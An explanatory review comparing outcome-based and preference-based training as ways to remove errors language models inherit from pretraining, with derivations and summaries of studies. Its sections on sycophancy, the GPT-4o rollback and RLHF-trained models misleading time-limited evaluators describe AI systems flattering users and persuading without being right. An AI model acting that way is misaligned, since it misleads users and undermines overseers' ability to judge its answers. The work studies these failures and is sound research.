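# Does training on real outcomes correct inherited errors better than preference training?

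## Inherited errors and the two ways of training against them

A large language model learns in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In the later stages, called post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. The pretraining text contains many falsehoods, and the model learns some of them. An inherited error is a false belief or wrong habit that the model picks up from this text.

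In post-training, developers can train against inherited errors with two kinds of signal. In preference training, they reward the answers that people or other models prefer. In outcome training, they reward answers that pass a check, such as matching a known solution, running correctly as a program, or predicting an event that then happens. Few experiments have directly tested which method removes more inherited errors.

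### Why predicting text reproduces falsehoods

Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of training text $x$. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. If seven in ten passages about smashed mirrors go on to mention bad luck, a model that continues with bad luck 70% of the time scores better than one that avoids the superstition.

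Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called the resulting answers imitative falsehoods and built an early benchmark to measure them. They wrote its 817 short questions, in 38 categories, so that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. One example is "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" passes, but the benchmark scores informativeness separately. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. It gave answers that were both informative and false on 42%.

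Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but uninformative answer about glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. We would expect this pattern if the errors come from learning the training text well.

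Odd phrasing that trips up larger models does not seem to explain the result, though it was a reasonable concern because Lin and colleagues had tried 437 of the questions on GPT-3 and thrown out those it reliably got right. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, even though they had not filtered the questions against it. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, and paraphrasing the original questions left the scores much the same. Lin and colleagues grant that these checks do not rule out a weakness tied to the meaning of the questions. The models date from 2019 to 2021 and had mostly been through pretraining only, so the scores do not show which later training works better.

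### Telling an inherited error from other mistakes

Many false answers do not come from false text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining would produce errors even from a flawless corpus. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model has to guess any birthday that appears in its training text once or never. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors come from a gap in knowledge. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, whereas a misconception would tend to produce the same wrong answer each time. Miscounting the letters in a word comes from a missing skill, because the model processes text in chunks rather than single letters. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied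 from the corpus as a separate factor, which they call "garbage in, garbage out".

Other errors are random. A model samples its answer from a probability distribution, so a model that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong by chance.

The hardest errors to identify are those where the model knows the truth but doesn't say it, repeating a myth under one prompt when it could answer correctly under another. In the TruthfulQA experiments, the choice of prompt considerably changed GPT-3's truthfulness but didn't significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative. The gain in truthfulness must therefore have come largely from evasive answers, which are weak evidence that the model knew the truth. Lin and colleagues conceded that there was then no systematic way to decide whether a model "really 'knows'" an answer. The distinction still matters for training,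 because getting a model to give an answer it already knows should be easier than teaching it a new one.

A cleaner test needs questions where the false belief and the truth give different answers, along with similar questions where they give the same answer. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) used both kinds to test a model's knowledge of rounding in the programming language Python. Python rounds a number ending in .5 to the nearest even integer, so 54.5 becomes 54, while the rule most people learned at school gives 55. On diagnostic items like 54.5, the small model Qwen3-4B-Base gave the school answer in 61% of samples. On matched neighbour items like 55.5, where both rules give the same result, it got 49 of 50 right. Random slips or a general inability to round would have caused errors on both kinds of item.

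The same method can also indicate that a model has not inherited an error. Chauhan and colleagues planned to study a misreading of "substring" in which the letters need only appear in the right order, not side by side. Their model accepted such pairs 52% of the time, but it accepted genuine substrings only 62% of the time. That looks like trouble handling characters, and they dropped the case.

### Shared and scattered errors

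Errors do more harm in training when they recur. A scattered error, which is specific to one question, tends to average out over a large enough sample, but averaging does not remove a shared error, which skews answers in the same direction across many questions, people or models.

Language models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which fail a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models also agreed substantially on questions that both got wrong, and more accurate models agreed more. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions from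 a large academic benchmark. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong options, the most popular wrong option would have drawn about 23% of the models. On seven questions, 36 or all 37 models chose the same wrong option.

When models give the same wrong answers, a second model is a poor safeguard against the first one's misconceptions. People share these misconceptions too, which is how they got into the training text. Agreement alone does not prove that the models inherited an error, though, since a badly worded question or a mistaken answer key would have the same effect.

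### Preference training, step by step

Preference training starts with a base model, which is the model before this training. The model receives a prompt and produces two or more answers. A judge picks the best one, and many thousands of these choices make up the data.

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model itself, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$. The standard way to connect these numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write in this form:

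$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Fitting infers the rewards from the judges' choices. If 70% of judges prefer the popular falsehood to the truth, the best-fitting reward for the falsehood is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Nothing in the procedure flags this as a mistake, because the reward model has fitted its data correctly.

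In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, produces new answers and the reward model scores them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model.

Preference training has two common variations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the first, which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The second replaces the human judge with a language model, which is cheaper but introduces that model's own errors. Still, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which human feedback, AI feedback and direct preference optimisation all reduced false answers, including some common misconceptions.

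### Outcome training, step by step

Training on real outcomes replaces the reward model with a check. The usual form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program decides whether an answer is correct. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box. A script extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working.

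The widespread method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turns these rewards into an update. The model answers one question several times, and each answer $i$ receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's own reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. Then the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times over the same questions.

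For rewards of 0 and 1, Mroueh (2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*) shows that if a share $p$ of the answers succeeds, the formula gives each success $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one of ten answers is true and the other nine repeat a misconception, the true answer gets +3 and each of the others −1/3. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare true answer, provided it appears at all. But if the answer key that the program checks against contains the misconception, the nine false answers get +1/3 each and the true one gets −3.

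So it matters a great deal where the check comes from, and the word "verifiable" covers very different things. Lambert, who was among those who coined the term RLVR, recalls that the first choice was "ground truth rewards". The name changed because a checking function can accept many different solutions where no single true answer exists. Roughly ordered, from the most human judgement to the least, the main kinds of outcome are these:

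- **Reference answer.** Somebody wrote down the solution, and the program only compares. If the writer believed that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, the model has to say 55.
- **Unit test.** The computer really runs the model's code, but a person or another model chose the inputs and the expected outputs.
- **Formal proof.** A proof checker verifies every step. People still decide which statement to prove, and whether it captures what they meant.
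- **Resolved event.** For a forecast the world provides the answer, and people provide the wording of the question and the rule for settling it.
- **Laboratory result.** The measurement does not depend on what anyone expected, though people chose what to measure and how to interpret it.

The argument for letting models learn from experience relies on the lower end of this list. At the upper end, training on outcomes can become indistinguishable from preference training because, as Mroueh notes, developers may have a language model judge correctness during training when there is no reference answer.

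### One formula for both

Underneath, both pipelines pursue much the same objective. They look for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from the base model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards reward. To solve the problem, set the derivative for each answer to zero while keeping the probabilities summing to one. This gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}}) = \beta r + \text{constant}$, and therefore

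$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The trained model is the base model with the probability of every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward $r$. This formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and finds that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. Direct training on preference pairs also relies on it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into Bradley-Terry leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

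Suppose a base model gives the truth 10% of the time and one popular falsehood the other 90%, and let $\beta = 3$. If the truth earns a reward of 1 and the falsehood 0, the odds on the truth grow by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. They go from 1:9 to roughly 20:9, and the truth rises to about 69%. If the falsehood earns the 1 instead, the odds shrink by the same factor and the truth falls to about 0.6%. The judges from before, 70% of whom preferred the falsehood, produce a reward gap of 0.85 the wrong way, and that already brings the truth down to about 0.9%. Had 70% preferred the truth, it would have risen to about 59%. (The gap between 59% and 69% is no verdict on the two methods, because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary.)

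The mathematics is the same in all these cases, and the source of the reward determines the direction. Fan (2026) argues more generally, in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, that the two pipelines differ at the level of this objective only in where the reward comes from. But a developer would infer different things from a bad reward in each. Shapira and colleagues treat a verifiable reward that favours the wrong answer as a specification failure, since a correct checker would have told right from wrong. A preference reward that favours the wrong answer, however, may be an accurate record of what the judges liked.

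Real training only approximates the formula. Lambert notes that many RLVR runs omit the drift penalty. For GRPO with the penalty, Mroueh derives another exponential reweighting, whose strength depends on the current success rate. He also proves that the success rate settles above its starting value, but success here means agreement with the key, so the proof also holds for a false key. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyse the penalty as implemented in practice and find that the resulting policy differs fundamentally from the exponential one. The percentages above therefore indicate the direction of the change much more reliably than its size.

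The formula also treats each prompt independently. In a real model, all prompts share one set of weights, so correcting the answer to one can carry over to similar prompts or make previously correct answers wrong.

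## What human preferences teach a model about a false belief

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. One answer agrees that the body converts muscle into fat. Another explains that muscle can shrink and fat can grow, but neither becomes the other. Some raters will pick the first answer because they believe the myth themselves. Others may know it's false but pick that answer because it sounds kinder. The reward model is trained on the raters' choices without their reasons, so both groups train it to score the false answer higher.

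Shapira and colleagues use this question as an example of sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. Sycophancy only partly overlaps with inherited error, because a sycophantic model will endorse a user's mistakes even if they appear nowhere in its training text, and a model can repeat a myth from that text to a user who has expressed no opinion. But the mathematics applies to any feature of an answer, including whether it repeats a misconception.

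### How raters' choices move the answers

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under the exponential reweighting formula, the trained model gives each answer its base probability times $e^{\beta r}/Z$, where $Z$ is the base model's average of $e^{\beta r}$. The share of false answers after training is therefore the base model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the share before training leaves a covariance:

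$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

False answers become more common exactly when, among the answers that the base model already produces, endorsing the belief goes together with a higher exponentiated reward. Because $g$ is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the base model's share of false answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the false and the corrective answers.

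The factor $p(1-p)$ means that training changes little when the base model is already nearly certain. When $\beta = 1$ and 70% of raters prefer the falsehood, its reward is 0.85 higher than the truth's. If the base model endorses the belief 50% of the time, training raises that to 70%, but a base rate of 1% rises only to 2.3%, and a model that never endorses the belief doesn't change. The same factor limits how much good raters can correct. If the base model repeats a myth 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer the truth, training lowers that rate only to 97.7%. Tripling the strength of training, to $\beta = 3$, lowers it to 89%.

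When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the shift is close to $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)$, and its direction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher mean reward. Strong optimisation puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers, so a few unusually persuasive falsehoods or unusually good corrections can reverse the direction.

The mean rewards come from the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices, the gap in mean reward equals the average log-odds that a false answer beats a corrective one. Counting wins can mislead, because false answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. Suppose nine in ten false answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 0.5% of the time. False answers then win 54% of the comparisons, but their mean reward is about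 0.16 lower, because an answer that loses so often must have a very low reward.

Preference training with weak optimisation makes a false belief rarer if raters' choices favour the truth on average, and more common if they favour the falsehood. This average is the mean log-odds of their choices over pairs of answers that differ on that belief. Either effect requires the base model to produce each answer at least some of the time.

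### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor answers that agree with the user over answers that stick to the facts. To factual questions, mostly from TruthfulQA and the quiz collection TriviaQA, they added either a hint from the user, such as a wrong guess, or a follow-up that challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

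Whether the reward favoured agreement or correction on a prompt also predicted behaviour under best-of-N sampling, in which a separate Llama 3 model generated several answers and the one with the highest reward was kept. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A public version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training. The count of prompts alone doesn't explain this rise, since the reward favoured correction on most of them.

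These percentages are probably rough. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in warmth or length, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for either. Some prompts also contain no false belief to endorse, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

As a remedy they propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its base level is

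$$\lambda^{*} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If every false answer scores 0.85 higher than every correction, the penalty $\lambda^{*}$ is 0.85. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty would help only modestly with inherited errors, because it only keeps the model from stating a false belief more often than it did after pretraining. Developers must also know which prompts contain a false belief, and if they know that, they could often reward the truth directly.

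### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters themselves like agreement. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71% of the raters' choices in held-out data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, though no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

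Their second experiment comes closer to inherited errors. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a convincing false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The drop from 95% suggests that the bare correction lost largely because it didn't explain the error. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The false answers were hard to beat because Sharma and colleagues had chosen each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

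Optimizing for human preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-N selection with the same preference model reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences at that stage cannot explain all of its sycophancy.

Agreeing with a user who is right is no fault, and the 2023 regression did not separate that case. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did so for three preference datasets. A language model graded whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer sided with the user. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

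| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when the user had the facts right than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, shows the reverse. These figures weaken the claim that raters in general teach flattery. But sound choices could still teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, a model may learn to associate reward with agreement. They did not test whether this happens.

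### Answers that convince without being right

Training can also make false answers harder for raters with little time to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. In one version of the story task, where the reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, approval of the answers rose by 9.4 points while accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. However, the reward for programs came from passing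 the two easiest tests, not from a preference model. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate how the students checked code.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code behind the story result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward model never received the story, and that the model in training received a version so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Neither model could distinguish true answers from false ones, so training could improve little except persuasiveness. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they used the same new model with the shortened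 stories, so the full story accounted for most of the gain.

That reverses the lesson for this one task, because a reward model trained on ordinary human votes taught a model to be accurate once the reward model had the source. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study or the other story setup, so it remains open whether a model trained with full information would still get better at fooling hurried people.

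Errors that people struggle to spot may also be harder to remove by training on correct answers. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, sorted false claims about images by how readily volunteers caught them within 20 seconds, then trained models to match reference answers. In the smallest model, training removed about 53% of the errors on easily caught claims but only 23% on hard-to-catch ones. When they penalised errors on the hard-to-catch claims more heavily, accuracy on those claims rose by a further 6 to 10 points across three models. At least for images, raters' failure to notice these errors is therefore only part of the reason they are hard to correct.

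### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

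The checks before release relied heavily on the same kind of approval. A small group of users seemed to like the new model in a trial, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the model anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The episode is good evidence that users' approval can reward bad answers. It is weaker evidence about inherited errors, since most of the reported behaviour concerned feelings and decisions. OpenAI also changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. Still, the case fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy will be greater when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, because that person will tend to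 favour their own belief, which a separate rater may not share.

### How much raters know, and how firmly

Raters catch many factual errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of two long answers. Raters called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.2 in its favour. But nobody already believes an invented date the way many people believe a popular myth, so raters' average accuracy on planted errors is weak evidence of how well they judge the questions where inherited errors matter most.

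Even specialists need time to check a claim, and they can misjudge claims in their own field. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a test in which PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in fields where they had published. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of them correctly.

Raters may also have only weak preferences for the answers they choose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice. 200 times, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants didn't notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which states that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

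The swap came after the choice, so this does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. If raters choose almost at random on close pairs, the result is mostly noise, which weakens a reward without reversing it. For example, if chance reverses a fifth of the labels, a 70% majority for the truth looks like 62%, and the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49 but still favours the truth. Wu also reversed labels at random before training two reward models. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average reward margin in one model, and reversing 33% halved it in the other. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal.

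Errors that many raters share, such as a common misconception, do more damage than random ones. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress could also cause shared errors, because people who label under the same stressful conditions might all start to reward different answers than they would when rested. They propose a way to test this but have not yet measured an effect.

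### When feedback corrects false beliefs

Human feedback has also reduced inherited errors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. It also made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising, where everything should come from the supplied text. Changing GPT-3's prompt did not produce a similar gain on TruthfulQA. Raters evidently knew the right answer often enough to help, although the result does not separate the effect of their preferences from that of the demonstrations.

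Despite this improvement, InstructGPT sometimes missed false premises in its instructions. Lin and colleagues later extrapolated its scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA linearly and estimated that even a model with $10^{20}$ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people.

Giving raters sources to check seems to help. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web and cited what it found. In *WebGPT* (2021), every version outperformed every GPT-3 model on TruthfulQA, and scores rose with model size, unlike GPT-3's. Much of the improvement may come from the search engine, since GPT-3 had to answer without one.

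Preference training can improve factual consistency when the judge has the relevant document. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had models write pairs of nearly identical summaries, so that style had less influence on which one was preferred. Two automatic metrics compared each summary with its source, and only pairs on which both metrics agreed were used for training. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs improved factual consistency in four quite different models. The judges were programs, however, and they checked only whether a summary matched its source, so a summary that repeated a myth from the source would still count as consistent.

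Another approach is to correct the preference data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer true or false and reverses pairs where the preferred answer was the false one. The model still trains on preferences, but the factual labels override the rater's choice, so the method works only as well as the labels are accurate. Replacing the human rater with an AI judge would not correct a mistake that the judge shares. Raters could also wait until an answer's consequences are known, which would give them some of the information that outcome training uses.

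Even preferences based on the right answer are not enough when the model rarely gives that answer. In *MedLLM* (2026), preference training on medical questions greatly widened the gap in probability between right and wrong answers but changed accuracy little. The model is tiny by current standards, with only 0.1 billion parameters, but the result fits the $p(1-p)$ factor, since preferences can only promote answers that a model already gives.

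### Aims that no outcome measures

Much of what people want from a model has no outcome to check. OpenAI says the aims of its reward signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. A test can confirm that muscle does not turn into fat, but it cannot easily determine whether the explanation was patient or how long the user needed it to be. People also disagree about these qualities. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI noted that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

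Most answers need to be both accurate and suitable in tone. Raters can be good judges of a correction's tone even when they are poor judges of its accuracy, but a single choice between two answers combines the two judgements. A rater who prefers a friendly answer that repeats a myth to a rude correction may only be objecting to the rudeness. Asking raters about accuracy and tone separately would keep the two judgements distinct, provided that the reward then gives accuracy enough weight.

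## AI judges that share the model's mistakes

An AI judge may be an ordinary chat model that picks the better answer, or a reward model, which usually starts as a pretrained language model too. Either way, the judge has learned from much the same kind of text as the model in training. If both learned the same myth from that text, the judge will tend to approve answers that repeat it, and training will reinforce those answers.

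### How a judge passes on its own errors

A judge without an answer key or a source can rely only on its own knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used the most accurate model from each of several developers as a judge, and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge gave the same one. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a correct answer counted as wrong when the judge was mistaken. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, it would penalise a model for correcting an error that the judge still makes.

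Judges that read whole answers have a similar bias. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without giving them the answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it on a multiple-choice version of the questions, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models improved more on tasks where the two differed more.

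### The values that reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference data overwrites what a reward model took from pretraining. They studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. This exhaustive token search finds the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling.

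They repeated the search with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

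The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, including the versions that had only been pretrained. Christian and colleagues also treated Llama as if someone had trained it from Gemma, and used the exponential reweighting formula to solve for the reward that would have produced it. After they gave less weight to tokens that neither model would use, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward and "Love" nearly the lowest, just above a formatting mark.

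The researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings, to see how much preference data it takes to remove the difference. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On a second dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the gap. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. A pair of public reward models called GRMs still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model.

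These results concern values, not factual errors, but they show that a reward model's scores can depend on its pretraining as well as on the preferences it was trained to predict. Misconceptions from pretraining may persist in the same way, especially when few preference pairs address them. One could test this by training reward models from different language models on the same comparisons and then having them score known misconceptions, but Christian and colleagues did not do this.

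### How often different models make the same mistake

A judge from another company helps only if its errors differ from the learner's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on a leaderboard of four-option questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

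A panel of judges has the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, set up ten judges by giving five open models two different prompts each, and had them choose the better answer in 1,133 pairs. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ between two judges' errors was 0.21. They converted this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

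With $n = 10$, this gives about 3.5. The three strongest judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91–93% of the pairs they judged, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on about 0.6%. For these judges, the rate was 7.7 times as high, or roughly 5%.

Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the benchmark's own labels. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for the open models, but those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For judges that disagree with the labels on only 8% of pairs, a few wrong labels could account for a substantial share of the joint errors. The experiment also did not show why strong judges make the same mistakes, so shared pretraining text is only one plausible reason.

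Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose judges with different errors. To estimate how differently 38 models write, they compressed the models' texts together, since a compressor saves more space when two texts share patterns. Then they measured how much more often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer than chance and tempting wrong options would explain, using ten benchmarks including TruthfulQA. On a scale where 0 is chance and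 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that wrote least alike.

The overlap between models' errors also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve the same problems and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and happened on 0.4% of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. It happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

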